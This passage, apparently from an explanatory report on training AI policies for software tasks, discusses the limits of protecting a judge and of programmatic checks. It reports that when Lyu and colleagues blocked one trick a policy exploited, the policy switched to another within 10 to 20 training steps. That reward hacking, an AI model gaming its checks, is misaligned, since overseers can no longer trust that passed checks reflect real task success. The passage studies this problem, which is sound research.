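The reward still depended mainly on whether the software task succeeded, so this is evidence that a judge can be protected, but not that it can replace outcome checks. The programs also catch only behaviour that someone thought to list. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick a policy exploited, the policy exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 to 20 training steps.
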